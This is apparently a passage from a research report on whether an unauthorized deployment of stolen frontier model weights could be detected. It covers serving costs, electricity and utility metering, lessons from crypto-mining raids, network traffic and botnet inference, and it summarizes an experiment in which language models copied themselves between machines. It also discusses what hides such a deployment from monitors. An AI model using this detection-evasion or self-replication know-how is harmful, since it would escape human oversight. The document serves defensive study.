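Some faults make a model's output less accurate without slowing it down, so an operator who watches only speed would miss them. Quilici and colleagues describe a test of SGLang, a widely used serving program, in which the model had to find 128 facts in a shared text of 127,500 tokens. It found only 2 because the software was putting cached data in the wrong places, and it found all 128 after a fix.

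Older chips are a poor way around the shortage, because a deployment on H200s would currently get very little done. K3 fits on H200s, but SemiAnalysis' *Kimi K3 2.8T — GB300 NVL72 vs H200* reports only 70 tokens a second per H200, compared with 11,814 per GB300 at 107 tokens a second per user. The H200s in the test could serve about one agent. If the test used 16 of them, the fewest that can hold the model, that agent would cost about $54,000 a month at Sarı's median on-demand price of $4.61. Quilici and colleagues attribute the poor result to K3's size and the lack of software tuned for these chips, so performance could improve a good deal.

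Suppliers sell spare capacity at a discount of about 46% for the latest chips, but they can take it back at short notice. The interruption can be brief if a replacement server is available. The operator has to load 1.56 TB of weights onto the new server, which takes under three minutes from a fast local drive. The model then has to reprocess each agent's history. For a prompt of about a million tokens, umans.ai measured 151 seconds without the cache and 2 seconds with it.

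Suppose the operator loses half an hour to an interruption after every five hours of work. That adds 10% to the cost of useful work, much less than the discount saves. A more serious problem would be finding no replacement server, or having no copy of the weights ready to load onto one. A week without a server means losing about a quarter of the month's work and delaying whatever the agents were doing.

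### How quickly software lowers the cost

The software for serving a new model is usually poor at release and improves within weeks. PyTorch's *Serving DeepSeek V4 on GB300 with SGLang* reports that throughput for DeepSeek V4 Pro, another large open model, rose from about 2,200 to 11,200 tokens a second per chip between April and June 2026, at the same speed per user. SemiAnalysis' *MI355X DeepSeek-V4-Pro on SGLang* (2026) reports a 110-fold gain for the same model in 26 days on a rival chip from AMD, mostly because the first version managed only 20 tokens a second per chip.

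K3 has improved in the same way. Its throughput on the GB300 rose from 8,047 tokens a second per chip in August to 19,064 in November, even though each user was getting text 44% faster. The comparison for the B200 is rougher. In July, umans.ai could serve two agents on 16 chips, while SemiAnalysis' November figure was about 13 agents, which appears to be for the same number of chips.

Much of the gain comes from removing waste. Quilici and colleagues describe a serving program that prepared new code for nearly every request because each had a different length. Using one version for all lengths raised output by 27%. Another change made the program alternate between reading new input and writing, which raised output by 141% but increased the median wait for a first token from 36.5 to 59 seconds. The longer wait would hardly affect an agent working overnight, though it would frustrate a person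 at a keyboard.

These improvements are mostly public and free, so an unauthorized operator running an open model benefits from them. Engineers at Nvidia, AMD and several software companies spent months tuning programs for K3 and DeepSeek, but nobody outside the developer has done this for a closed model, whose design is secret. A thief who also took the developer's serving software would avoid this problem. With only the weights, the thief would start with something closer to umans.ai's two agents, and could reuse the public work only where the stolen model's design resembles an open model's.

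Estimates of the footprint also go out of date as software improves. A workload that needed a full rack of GB300s in August would have fitted on about 30 of them in November. But better software can't reduce the number of chips below what the memory requires, so an operator who wants just one agent still has to rent all eight.

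## How much electricity would it draw, and could a grid operator tell?

At full load, the single server draws about 15 kW, the single rack about 136 kW and the large cluster about 19 MW, not counting cooling. A utility would notice the cluster because someone has to build a grid connection for it, but the cluster would look like any other data centre. The server might never attract attention. Utilities have found thousands of illegal cryptocurrency mines, but mostly because the miners were stealing electricity, a clue that an operator who pays the bill doesn't give them.

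### From chips to kilowatts

NVIDIA lists the power consumption of its eight-chip B300 server as 14.5 kW, with a maximum of 15 kW. Supermicro's *SuperCluster GB300 NVL72* (2026) gives 132 to 140 kW for the 72-chip rack. Lenovo gives 118 kW liquid-cooled and 18 kW air-cooled for its version, or 136 kW in total.

The large cluster's 139 racks would draw 18.9 MW. Building it from 1,250 ordinary servers would bring that to 18.1 MW, so the choice of hardware makes little difference to the power draw.

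The table adds 20% to these figures for cooling and power conversion, which is reasonable for a modern data centre but optimistic for an improvised room. The comparison with houses uses 852 kWh a month, the approximate consumption of an average US household according to The National's *Illegal crypto mining burdening electricity grid, Iranian authorities warn* (2026). This is equivalent to a constant draw of 1.2 kW.

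| | Computers alone | With 20% for cooling | Equivalent in US homes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single server | 14.5 kW | 17 kW | 15 |
| Single rack | 136 kW | 163 kW | 140 |
| Large cluster | 18.9 MW | 23 MW | 19,000 |

A large supermarket averages very roughly 200 to 300 kW, so the rack, which is about the size of a wardrobe, uses somewhat less power than a supermarket. The cluster uses about as much as a large factory.

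Each of the seven agents on the single server uses only about 2 kW, as much as an electric kettle, and each of the 250 on the rack uses about half a kilowatt.

### Why power says little about output

A meter records energy, and the energy needed for a token varies enormously. Vellaisamy, Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Characterization of Request and Token Energy Costs for LLM Inference Workloads*, measured it on single H100 and H200 chips. They describe the energy used to answer a batch of requests as

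energy = fixed energy + N × energy per step

where N is the number of tokens in each answer. The fixed part covers reading the prompts and setting up the computation. Each step then adds one token to every answer in the batch. Dividing the total by N and by the number of requests gives the energy per token.

Energy per token can fall while total energy use rises. In one test, a small model answered 16 requests at once, each with about 4,000 tokens of context. It used 7.46 joules per token when answers were 10 tokens long and 0.72 when they were 512 tokens long, because the longer answers spread the fixed energy over more output. The energy for the whole batch still rose from 1.19 to 5.93 kilojoules.

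Batching reduced energy use per token especially sharply in mixture-of-experts models. One of them, OLMoE-1B-7B, used 22.5 joules per token when it served a single request and 1.8 when it served 16 at once. With eight times as much context, the reduction was about 4-fold instead of 13-fold, so an operator of long-running agents would gain less from batching than these short requests suggest.

Between the most and least efficient settings, energy per token differed by a factor of 447, but the chips' average power differed only by a factor of 2.8 (181 watts against 516). One reason is that a chip with a model loaded draws a good deal of power even when idle. Where Vellaisamy and colleagues estimated this idle power, it accounted for a median of 52% of the energy used, and 79% for short answers to single requests.

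These models had at most about 14 billion parameters and ran on one chip with largely untuned software, so their energy figures don't apply to Kimi K3. At the manufacturers' full-power figures, and with the agents' average of about 16 output tokens a second, K3 would use about 130 joules per output token on the single server and 34 on the rack. The weak relationship between power and output very likely does apply to K3, so a utility could tell that the machines were on but not whether they served one agent or a full load.

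The shape of the load over time is slightly more informative. An H200 running an 8-billion-parameter model drew 559 watts while mainly processing prompts, and 273 watts over requests with longer answers. A server handling many sessions does both at once, which evens out its total draw. Agents that work around the clock produce a nearly flat load, whereas the load from a service for human customers follows their waking hours.

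Training produces a more distinctive pattern because thousands of chips compute in step, so their power use rises and falls together, as NVIDIA's *How New GB300 NVL72 Features Provide Steady Power for AI* explains. These swings can disturb the grid, so NVIDIA added energy storage to the rack's power supplies. In its test, this cut peak demand on the grid by 30% and removed most of the rapid fluctuations. The storage holds 65 joules per chip, enough for about 35 milliseconds at full power, so it can't hide slower changes by itself, though other features of the rack limit how fast the load ramps up and down. A utility would therefore find it harder to recognise training by its rapid power fluctuations with each new generation of hardware.

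### What a utility measures

The customer's meter is the most obvious source of evidence. A smart meter typically records consumption every 15 to 60 minutes. If someone installed the single server in an average American house, monthly consumption would rise from about 850 kWh to 13,500 kWh, and a simple search of the billing records would find it. But the same search would also find farms, workshops and homes with heated pools. The utility sells electricity, so a customer who uses 16 times as much and pays for it isn't obviously a problem.

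Many utilities also meter the transformers that supply a street or a group of buildings. They can then calculate

unexplained loss = energy leaving the transformer − sum of customers' meter readings − normal losses in the wires

Suppose a transformer supplies 130 kW, of which customers' meters record 126 kW and 4 kW is lost in the wires. If someone adds a 17 kW load that bypasses the meter, the transformer supplies 147 kW (ignoring the small extra loss in the wires), but the meters still total 126 kW, so 17 kW is unaccounted for. If the same load runs through a working meter, both totals rise by 17 kW and no power is unaccounted for. Comparing the totals can therefore be a very good way to find theft, but it can't detect a load that is metered and paid for.

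The third source is the request for a connection. Many existing connections can supply a 17 kW load, but a rack usually needs a commercial supply, and the large cluster needs a substantial grid connection. The utility would learn the address, the customer's name and the power required, months or years before the machines started.

Most formal thresholds for extra scrutiny are far above the demand of the smaller deployments. FERC's *Docket No. RM26-4-000*, the US federal energy regulator's proceeding on large loads, generally defines them as demand above 20 MW. The large cluster would just exceed that with cooling included. In June 2026 the regulator issued orders to six regional grid operators instead of writing one national rule, according to Texas RE's *Large Load Development*. Willkie's *FERC Directs Grid Operators to Reform Procedures for Large Loads* (2026), a law firm's summary, describes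 the orders as meant to connect large customers while keeping the grid reliable and protecting those who pay for it.

Texas has a higher threshold. Greenberg Traurig's *Texas Senate Bill 6 Update* describes a draft rule from March 2026 with connection standards for new loads of 75 MW or more, over three times the large cluster's demand. The draft would require disclosures and substantial financial commitments, mainly to keep utilities from building lines for projects that never go ahead. The Texas Legislature's *S.B. No. 6* also makes large customers contribute to the cost of connecting them. The American Public Power Association notes that sites that generate all their own power and have no grid connection generally fall outside the Texas connection process, though they may still have to register with the state.

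The EU's 2023 Energy Efficiency Directive sets a much lower threshold. It requires data centres with at least 500 kW of installed computing equipment to report their energy use every year, and four racks would be enough to reach that. But the data centre's owner files the report, which covers energy, water and efficiency, so an owner running a stolen model could complete it truthfully without mentioning the model.

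### How utilities found illegal mines

Cryptocurrency mining is the best available precedent, because it also involves rows of computers running day and night, often in buildings meant for something else. (Mining on hijacked computers, which uses the victims' power, is a separate matter.)

Malaysia has published the most detailed figures. According to a ministry's written reply, the national utility, Tenaga Nasional, found 13,827 premises that used electricity illegally for mining between 2020 and August 2025, at a cost of RM4.57 billion, or about $1.1 billion (Eng, 2025, *RM4.57 bil in power stolen for crypto mining since 2020, Parliament told*). *Malaysia seized 75,000 mining rigs. The grid wars are real* (2026) cites a later statement to parliament that 75,578 machines were seized in 3,049 raids from 2022 to May 2026.

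That averages about 25 machines per raid. Mining machines typically draw 2 to 3.5 kW each, according to an Iranian official quoted in Iran International's *Crypto mining accounts for up to 20% of Iran’s power shortage* (2025). The average raided site therefore drew perhaps 50 to 90 kW, more than the single server but less than the single rack. So loads of this size can be found under some conditions.

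Finding them took a long time, though. The average loss per premises was about RM330,000. Malay Mail's *Bitcoin mining electricity theft costs Malaysia RM700m a year, says deputy minister* (2026) reports that in May 2026 inspectors in the city of Kuantan examined two houses suspected of stealing about RM34,000 of electricity a month between them. If those houses were typical, the average mine ran for over a year and a half before anyone stopped it. Larger mines would reach the same loss sooner, so the true average time could be much shorter.

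There is little sign that detection has become quicker. In the state of Melaka, the utility found 85 cases in 2025 and 30 in 2024, according to Bernama's *Bitcoin Mining* (2026). Dividing the losses by the cases gives about RM349,000 per case in both years. More inspections or more mining could explain the rise in cases, but if the utility had been catching miners sooner, the loss per case should have fallen. (The match between the two years is so close that the utility may have used a standard estimate.)

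Амурская правда's *ДРСК выявила незаконную майнинговую ферму* (2026) describes how a utility found an illegal mine in Russia's Amur region. Engineers noticed that both load and losses had risen sharply on one section of the network, so they measured the load at individual customers and found 16 mining machines behind a tampered meter. An honest customer running the same machines would also have raised the load, but the losses pointed to a crime. The same branch of the utility has found six mines since 2022.

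Much larger thefts can also last for months. Near Krasnoyarsk, a utility found 150 mining machines in a hangar in November 2026, after about half a year of unmetered use, according to Вести.ru's *Ущерб от работы нелегальной криптофермы под Красноярском превысил 18 млн рублей*. The utility's preliminary estimate of the missing energy is 5,000 MWh, which averages about 1.1 MW over six months, or the power of eight racks. That is 7.6 kW per machine, more than twice the usual figure, so either the machines were unusually powerful or the estimate is too high.

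Public complaints, rather than utilities' own measurements, led to the discovery of some of these sites. Malaysian police seized 259 machines at seven premises after the public reported power disruptions, according to Bernama's *Police Bust Illegal Bitcoin Mining, Seize Equipment Worth Nearly RM1 Mln* (2026). In the Iranian city of Ahvaz, residents complained about voltage drops caused by 108 machines in an abandoned factory. In such cases, people noticed the load only because it overloaded wires that weren't sized for it. A customer who had asked for a suitable connection wouldn't have caused the disruption.

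### Iran, where paying isn't enough

Most of the Malaysian and Russian cases involve tampering with meters or bypassing them. *TNB loses RM4.6b to crypto theft* explains that Malaysia has no specific law on crypto mining, so the offence is in how miners connect to the grid. Mining there is legal for anyone who obtains the power properly and pays taxes.

Iran is a closer parallel to unauthorized AI, because the authorities want to find unauthorized cryptocurrency mining even when the miner pays for the electricity. Iranian law allows them to confiscate unregistered machines, and power is so heavily subsidised that even miners who pay for it cost the state money. The authorities therefore have to detect the mining itself as well as any electricity theft.

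By March 2025, Iranian authorities had seized over 240,000 cryptocurrency mining machines in three years, with a combined load of about 800 MW. The state electricity company, Tavanir, estimated that some 700,000 more were still running and drawing 2,000 MW, according to Iran International's *Iran says 240,000 cryptocurrency mining rigs seized in crackdown* (2025). On those figures, the authorities had found only about a quarter of the machines.

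A few months later, an internet outage during the conflict with Israel gave Tavanir a rough way to check its estimate. National demand fell by 2,400 MW, which the company attributed to more than 900,000 illegal machines going offline. That works out to a plausible 2.7 kW per machine, but the real number of machines may be lower, because wars and internet outages also close offices and factories, and a company struggling with blackouts has a reason to blame miners. Tavanir could not have located any of the machines from the total, even if it was correct.

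Iran has relied heavily on people to find miners' addresses. In 2021 it used spies to look for them, Fortune (2021) reported. Tavanir now offers rewards of up to about $2,300 for tips, and one of its deputy directors called identification difficult, "especially in large industrial areas". Industrial estates ordinarily draw loads that would be absurd in a house. An AI operator would have good reason to choose an industrial building anyway, since a rack needs heavy wiring and liquid cooling.

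### Would an AI operator steal power?

Cryptocurrency miners steal electricity because it is one of their main costs, but it is a minor cost for the single server. With cooling, the server uses about 12,700 kWh a month, which costs about $1,300 at ten cents per kWh, compared with about $35,000 in rent. Even for a large owner, electricity is only around a tenth of the full cost.

Stealing the power would therefore save little and would expose expensive chips to the search for power theft, the one kind of search that utilities are good at. An operator with enough money for the hardware would probably pay for the electricity. The 13,827 discoveries in the mining record show a lot about how utilities catch thieves but much less about whether they would catch this operator, and should not be treated as evidence that they would.

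If the machine is hijacked, its owner pays for the electricity without knowing. 15min's *Jonavietis darbdavio elektrą naudojo kriptovaliutoms kasti* reports a similar case, in which Lithuanian prosecutors accused a man of mining cryptocurrency with his employer's electricity, at a cost of more than €128,000. If the power passed through the employer's meter, the utility's accounts would have balanced, and whoever checked the employer's bills would have been best placed to notice.

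### Could software recognise AI in a power curve?

Engineers have long tried to use a building's total electricity use to identify which appliances are running, a technique called non-intrusive load monitoring. A kettle and a refrigerator are fairly easy to tell apart because they switch on and off in characteristic ways. A server that runs all day at nearly constant power produces few such changes in power, and a smart meter that records one value every 15 minutes misses most of them.

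Power measurements taken at the chip are much more informative than meter readings for a whole building. In the tests by Vellaisamy and colleagues, the mixture-of-experts models drew 244 to 270 watts while mainly reading prompts, less than half as much as the 8-billion-parameter conventional model. Readings from every chip might therefore show something about the kind of model and what it was doing, but they belong to whoever runs the server. Each chip reading is an average over one second, while a 15-minute meter reading combines 900 such intervals and includes the lights, the cooling and every other machine in the building.

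False alarms would be a serious problem even for a good detector. At a utility with ten million customers, a program that wrongly flagged 1% of them would raise 100,000 false alarms. When the utility is looking for stolen electricity, it can reduce that number by investigating only where a transformer's reading doesn't match the total on its customers' meters. It has no similar check for customers who pay for all their electricity, because their use doesn't create a mismatch.

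Software that detects cryptocurrency mining has the advantage that mining may itself be illegal. Even a program that identified AI servers from meter data without error would list mostly lawful ones, and the utility would have to ask the customers what they were running.

### What heat adds

Almost all the electricity a computer uses turns into heat. The single server gives off as much heat as ten electric heaters, and its operator has to get that heat out of the building. In Malaysia, authorities looking for bitcoin miners who steal electricity fly drones over shops and abandoned houses to detect unexpected heat, and police carry handheld sensors that detect irregular power use (The Star, *Bitcoin miners hunted after stealing US$1bil of electricity from Malaysian grid*, 2025).

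Unlike the transformer calculation, heat imaging works whether or not the customer pays for its electricity. It can reveal a warm house that is supposed to be empty, or pick out one unit in a row of shops that share a transformer. But bakeries, laundries and restaurant kitchens are hot too, so a warm roof is mainly a reason to check the records or visit.

Its value depends on how strange the heat is for the place. An image of a data centre shows a hot building with large coolers, as everyone expects. The single rack would also be harder to pick out from above than its power suggests, because liquid carries away about 85% of its heat, and in a large building that heat leaves through the shared cooling plant. (Satellite images can help to find whole data centres, which is a different task.)

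Size alone doesn't guarantee that anyone will act, either. The Star reports that bitcoin miners moved into a nearly empty shopping mall in early 2022. They had left by early 2025, but only after a TikTok video of the operation went viral.

### A rack inside a data centre

A utility usually bills a commercial data centre for the whole site, through one meter or a few. In a 20 MW data centre, a rack that draws 136 kW accounts for 0.7% of the load. The site's total load changes by more than that when the weather changes or a customer starts a large job. Microsoft plans a 2 GW data centre in Texas, according to Utility Dive, and even the 10,000-chip cluster would account for only about 1% of its load.

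The rack may not add its full power to the total. If it was already switched on, the unauthorized model adds only the difference between an idle machine and a busy one. If the model replaces another job, the total may hardly change. A better utility meter would not help, because the site is using the amount of electricity its owner expects and pays for.

The data centre's owner is better placed than a utility to notice such a deployment, because owners commonly measure power for each rack or circuit, partly to avoid overloading it. NVIDIA's *DGX SuperPOD Architecture*, a reference design for large clusters, plans for about 56 kW in a rack of four B300 servers, so an owner who follows it has to know where that power goes. An owner can also compare a rack's power with the jobs or customer assigned to it. A rack that draws 50 kW while the schedule lists it as idle is a much stronger sign of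 unauthorized use than anything a utility could find at the edge of the site.

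## What would show on the network, and could a botnet run the model?

The most noticeable network event in an unauthorized deployment is the transfer of the weights. Kimi K3's weights are 1.56 TB, which takes hours to transfer on most connections. Once the model is running, the text it writes uses little bandwidth, and defenders are more likely to notice what the agents do to other people's systems. A botnet of home computers could run K3 in principle, but it would need at least 130 machines that all stay online and would take about five seconds to generate each token.

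### A huge file, then a trickle of text

The time to copy a file is

time = 8 × file size in bytes / connection speed in bits per second

where the 8 converts bytes to bits. The table applies this to K3 and to a model of 9.7 trillion parameters, Li's first estimate for GPT-5.5, stored in K3's format, which takes about 4.5 bits per parameter on average.

| Connection speed | Kimi K3 (1.56 TB) | 9.7 trillion parameters (5.4 TB) |
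|---|---|---|
| 100 Mb/s | 35 hours | 5 days |
| 1 Gb/s | 3.5 hours | 12 hours |
| 10 Gb/s | 21 minutes | 72 minutes |

Real transfers take longer, because other traffic shares the connection.

The text is tiny by comparison. A full rack runs about 250 agents, each averaging about 16 output tokens a second. At four bytes per token, the rack produces 16 kB a second, or 0.13 Mb/s. Even if all 250 agents wrote at once at their full 76 tokens a second, the total would be 0.6 Mb/s, less than a typical video call. At the average rate, the rack would take about three years to output as many bytes of text as there are in the model's weights.

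Formatting and addressing data add to this, and can easily exceed the text in size when a server sends each token separately. The agents' requests can add far more, since the median request in SemiAnalysis' benchmark has 142,016 tokens of input for 444 of output. The rack receives about 41 Mb/s if the agent software runs on a different machine from the model, but none of that input reaches the network if both run on the same machine. So the traffic depends more on where the operator runs the agent software than on how much work the model is doing.

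The developer is in the best position to see the weights leave. In May 2025 Anthropic began to limit the bandwidth out of the computing environments that hold its weights, since a file this large takes a long time to send over a slow connection. A terabyte arriving at a small office would be unusual, but customers of cloud providers that rent out accelerators download K3 and other large models all the time.

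### What the agents' own work gives away

If an agent opens one 2 MB web page a minute, it downloads about 500 times as many bytes as it writes. An agent that sends phishing emails produces mail traffic, and one that scans for vulnerable machines contacts thousands of unrelated addresses. Scanning is the most conspicuous of these activities, because defenders watch blocks of unused addresses where any incoming connection is suspect. But much ordinary malware also scans, so a scan alone doesn't show that an AI model is behind it. An agent doing research or programming on its own server may hardly use the network.

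Agents may also work on computers inside an organisation while the model runs elsewhere. Canale and Soulis (2026), in *Detecting Shadow AI*, studied a milder case, in which employees run agents without their IT department's approval. They argue that behaviour alone can't identify an agent, because every agent has a "behavioural twin", the same program connected to a service unrelated to AI. A software installer, for example, keeps a connection open and runs commands, as an agent does.

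The researchers tested this on one Windows workstation with 12 synthetic agents, 3 AI components and 9 harmless workloads, running each five times. Two simple rules based on behaviour flagged every harmless twin. The researchers' own detector, which also checks whether a program is connected to a known AI service, flagged no twins and found every agent in most runs. However, it detected an agent that worked intermittently in only about one scan in three.

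The detector relies on a catalogue of 184 entries for AI services. A stolen model on a private server wouldn't be in any such catalogue, so an agent using it would look much like one of the twins. Canale and Soulis also point out that a model on the same machine as the agent creates no outside traffic. They say their detector finds such models only if they use a default port or software it is set up to recognize.

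### Recognising AI traffic under encryption

Encryption hides the content of a message but usually leaves its size, timing and direction visible. Most AI services send an answer in small pieces as the model writes it, so the size and timing of the packets partly reflect the lengths of the words and the speed of the model.

Encrypted traffic can reveal which model produced it. In *A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks*, Pouryousef, Lopez and colleagues (2026) recorded 60,000 encrypted exchanges with ten small open models and trained a program to tell the models apart. The program was right 97.7% of the time on average across the models, compared with 10% for guessing. With 20 models, it was still right 92% of the time. It did nearly as well using only features of bursts, which are uninterrupted runs of packets traveling in the same direction, as it did using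 all 168 features.

Agents also leave patterns in encrypted traffic, and *Exposing LLM User Privacy via Traffic Fingerprint Analysis* (2025) describes a method that uses them to identify which agent produced the traffic. Canale and Soulis give the method's F1 score, which penalises both missed cases and false alarms, as 0.866 out of 1. Pouryousef and colleagues inferred what kind of task a team of agents was doing from the traffic of a single member, with 66% to 78% accuracy.

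Finding an unauthorized model would be harder than these tests, though. In the main test, every exchange came from one of ten models, and the program only had to choose among them. A defender would first have to pick out the AI traffic from everything else on the network, and would have no recordings of a stolen model's traffic to train the program on.

The developer could record its own model's traffic pattern, but that might not help it recognize a stolen copy. Pouryousef and colleagues interpret the pattern as a fingerprint of the whole serving system, including the software that packages the text. Two models built on the same 14-billion-parameter base were easy to tell apart, while the program sometimes confused models with different designs. A thief who ran the same weights with different software and chips could well produce a different pattern. Rewording the prompts cut accuracy from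 93.2% to 69.5% in one test.

McDonald and Bar Or (2025), in *Whisper Leak*, tackled the low base rate more directly. They tried to pick out conversations about money laundering from the encrypted traffic of 28 commercial models. For 17 of the models, they project that a program could find 5% to 20% of the target conversations without any false alarms, even with 10,000 other conversations for each target.

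The data don't support that projection. Each model answered at most 11,716 background questions, so a program that made no mistakes on them could still have a true false-alarm rate of around one in 4,000. At 10,000 to one, that rate would produce more than ten false alarms for every conversation the program found. The background was also all questions to the same AI model, with no video calls, downloads or games.

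All these methods need traffic between a user and a distant model. They might help against an operator who sells access to a stolen model, but they would find nothing if the agents and the model share a server.

### The footprint of a model that copies itself

In May 2026 Palisade Research, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, published an experiment in which models copied themselves from machine to machine. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* describes the whole process, including the transfer of the weights, the serving software and the agent software. The researchers had deliberately weakened the target machines, and the results are useful here because they show how much data the models copied and how fast.

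The largest model that copied itself had 122 billion parameters and about 119 GB of weights. Each copy took 30 to 60 minutes. Moving 119 GB in that time requires an average speed of at least 260 to 530 Mb/s, which is ordinary for a data centre but faster than most homes can upload. K3's weights are 13 times as large, so copying them over the same connections would take roughly 7 to 13 hours.

A longer chain used a model with 27 billion parameters, small enough for a single accelerator. The chain began on a machine in Canada and reached others in the United States, Finland and India within 2 hours and 41 minutes, an average of about 54 minutes for each of the three copies.

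The researchers list four signals a defender could observe: large file transfers, unusual use of the accelerators, new processes of the serving program vLLM, and network scanning. The transfers and scanning are visible on the network. The other two are visible only on the machine itself, so its owner or cloud provider would have to detect them.

They also give four reasons why detection is hard in practice:

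- The agents used several different methods to move the weights, so no single rule covers them all.
- Each replica had different file locations, startup scripts and settings.
- Companies that work with AI routinely move large models and start new model servers.
- A copy takes less than an hour, whereas organisations took a median of 10 days to detect an intrusion, according to a 2024 report by the security company Mandiant.

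The researchers think the main bottleneck to replication would probably be finding reachable, badly protected machines with suitable accelerators and enough disk space. Their experiment didn't test this search, because the prompt told the agent which machine to go to. A model that doubled its copies every hour would have over 16 million after one day if it could find a suitable machine for each copy.

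Most of the scanning would happen during the search, so the experiment omitted what may be the noisiest part of the footprint. The targets also had no intrusion detection. The experiment shows how quickly a copy can be running, but it hardly tests whether a defended network would detect it. O'Reilly, an outside expert quoted in Futurism's *Be Fruitful and Multiply*, said malware has copied itself for decades, but as far as he knew, nobody had done this with a locally run language model outside a laboratory.

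### Counting model servers from outside

Anyone can look for model servers by sending a short request to every public address on the internet and recording which ones respond. Most published counts cover Ollama, a free program for running models on one's own computer. By default, it accepts requests only from the computer it runs on, but changing one setting opens it to the internet.

For *Silent Brothers*, published in January 2026, SentinelLABS worked with Censys, a company that scans the internet, and found 175,108 different hosts in 130 countries over 293 days. Most were short-lived, and about 36% appeared only once. A core of about 23,000 hosts, or 13%, accounted for nearly 76% of the observations.

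Other counts differ widely. Censys' *Ollama Drama* (2025) found 10,600 public hosts in September 2025, of which about 1,500 answered a test question. *Ollama Bleeding Llama and Windows Auto-Update RCE* (NewMaxx, 2026) reports that the security company Cyera estimated roughly 300,000 in May 2026. The counts differ partly because a count over ten months includes every host that was visible at any point, and may include the same home computer several times if its address changed. The number also depends on what the scan looks for. Over a quarter of the servers in the 2025 count were not on Ollama's usual port, so a scan of that port alone would have missed them.

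These servers mostly run small models. The most common size was 8 to 14 billion parameters, found on 26% of hosts, and 72% of the stored models used four-bit formats. A server offering a frontier model would look very odd in such a survey, because anyone who queries a server can see the names of its models.

But a scan finds only servers that respond to requests from anyone. The operator of a stolen model has good reason to keep its server closed, so the counts mainly measure how many people have misconfigured their own machines, though criminals do use such machines. SentinelLABS also could not classify the type of network for 16% to 19% of the hosts, depending on the method. If a host is in a private home, a security team may have no way to reach the owner or switch off the machine.

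### One model on 130 home computers

A botnet has many machines, but each has little memory. A good gaming computer might have a graphics card with 12 GB. At that size, one copy of K3, which takes up 1,561 GB, would need about 130 devices, and more to leave room for the sessions' working memory.

The usual way to divide a model over the internet is to give each device a few consecutive layers. The first device does its part and sends the intermediate result to the next, and so on down the chain. The last device produces a token, and the whole trip begins again for the next one. The delay is therefore

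time per token = number of hops × time per hop

With 130 hops at 40 ms each, a token takes 5.2 seconds, even if the computation takes no time. The median agent reply of 444 tokens would take 38 minutes, compared with about six seconds on the single server.

The 40 ms figure is reasonable. *Distributed Generative Inference of LLM at Internet Scales with Multi-Dimensional Communication Optimization* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports about 58 ms for each transfer between machines in Maryland, North Carolina and Pennsylvania, compared with 10 ms inside a data centre. Those transfers carried data for 32 requests at once, so a single request would travel somewhat faster. Transfers between continents would be slower.

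The figure of 130 devices is more doubtful. Moonshot AI lists 93 layers for K3, so an average layer is about 17 GB, more than one 12 GB device can hold. The operator would have to split each layer across at least two devices and pass data between them. The table shows how the delay depends on each device's memory.

| Memory per device | Share of the model on each | Devices | Time per token at 40 ms per hop |
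|---|---|---|---|
| 12 GB | Equal parts, ignoring layers | 130 | 5.2 seconds |
| 12 GB | Half a layer | 186 | 7.4 seconds |
| 24 GB | One layer | 93 | 3.7 seconds |
| 80 GB | Four layers | 24 | 1.0 second |

The chain also moves a lot of data for the little text it produces. Each device passes on an intermediate result of 7,168 numbers, or about 14 kB at two bytes each. Over 130 hops, that makes 1.9 MB of traffic for a token of about four characters. SemiAnalysis' *Inference Dashboard* describes how K3 also combines results from different depths of the model, so a device might have to pass on more than this.

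Each device sends only 14 kB every five seconds, which nobody would notice. Reading a long prompt sends far more data, because every token of the prompt also has to go through the chain. For a prompt of 142,016 tokens, each device would send about 2 GB to the next. On a home connection that uploads at 20 Mb/s, sending that much takes nearly 14 minutes.

A single computer with a large, fast disk could run K3 about as fast as the botnet. By the earlier calculation, it would need several seconds per token if it read the model's experts from the disk. *DeepInfer-Mac* (2026) used this approach to run a smaller model, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, which is in the 750-billion-parameter class, on one laptop with 24 GB of memory. The laptop produced one token every 1.4 to 4.8 seconds and took over five minutes to read a prompt of 3,764 tokens.

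### What batching and smaller models change

The operator can send data for many sessions through the chain together. Chen and colleagues describe the time for a hop as

time per hop = network delay + (sessions × data per session) / link speed

For K3 on 20 Mb/s links, each session adds about 6 ms to the 40 ms delay on each link. One session would get a token every 5.9 seconds. With 32 sessions, each agent would wait 29 seconds for a token, about five times as long, but total output would rise about sixfold, to 1.1 tokens a second.

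Most devices in such a chain are idle at any moment, so the operator can raise output by splitting the sessions into groups that move through the chain one after another. Chen and colleagues built a system called BloomBee that does this, compresses the data and chooses how many layers to put on each machine. Together, grouping and compression raised output by 76% on 20 Mb/s links. The system reached 67 tokens a second with 32 requests, or about two for each. But it ran a 30-billion-parameter model on three powerful graphics cards, and the researchers simulated slow links by limiting bandwidth inside a data centre. Home connections would add more delay.

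Delay is the harder problem. *Distributed Inference and Fine-tuning of Large Language Models Over The Internet* (2023) reports that Petals, a system for volunteers who share their graphics cards, ran the 176-billion-parameter model BLOOM on 14 servers across Europe and North America at 0.83 tokens a second. In a controlled test with ten graphics cards and ten users, cutting the bandwidth from 1 Gb/s to 100 Mb/s lowered the speed only from 1.17 to 1.05 tokens a second per user. Raising the round-trip delay to 100 ms then lowered it to 0.34. If each of the 130 devices in K3's chain were as slow as each of those 14 servers, a token would take about 11 seconds, so the estimate of five seconds is probably optimistic.

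Speculative decoding would reduce the number of trips, since each trip could check several guessed tokens. But every guess adds data to every hop, so BloomBee switched the method off on slow links.

The most effective change is to use fewer and larger machines. In *Parallax*, Tong, Jiang and colleagues (2025) ran a 32-billion-parameter model on seven consumer graphics cards in separate data centres, about 10 ms apart. Their scheduler tries to keep each chain short and within one region because, in their experience, another hop adds much more time than the extra device saves.

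But a model of that size fits on one good gaming computer at four bits per parameter. A criminal who is satisfied with it can put a complete copy on each suitable machine and avoid the chain. Splitting a model across many homes makes sense only if it is too large to run in any one of them, and splitting works worst for models that large.

Reliability is just as serious a problem. If each of 130 devices is online 99% of the time, independently of the others, all of them are online together only 27% of the time, or 0.1% if each is online 95% of the time. The operator would therefore need spare copies of every part of the model. Petals includes a method for replacing failed servers. In a test with a 1% chance of failure at each transfer, it ran at 3.4 tokens a second, compared with 0.18 for a simpler system that started again after each failure. That test used a small model split into four parts,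 and a chain of 130 devices would have many more places to fail.

### How defenders find botnets

Defenders have four main ways to find a botnet:

- Traffic patterns can reveal an infected machine, which may contact the same unfamiliar address every few minutes or suddenly send large amounts of data.
- The control server, from which the operator sends commands, is a central point. Analysts who obtain a sample of the malware can often find the server's address and then see which machines connect to it.
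- A sinkhole is a server that defenders put in the control server's place, usually by taking over its internet name. The infected machines then report to the defenders, who can count them and warn the owners.
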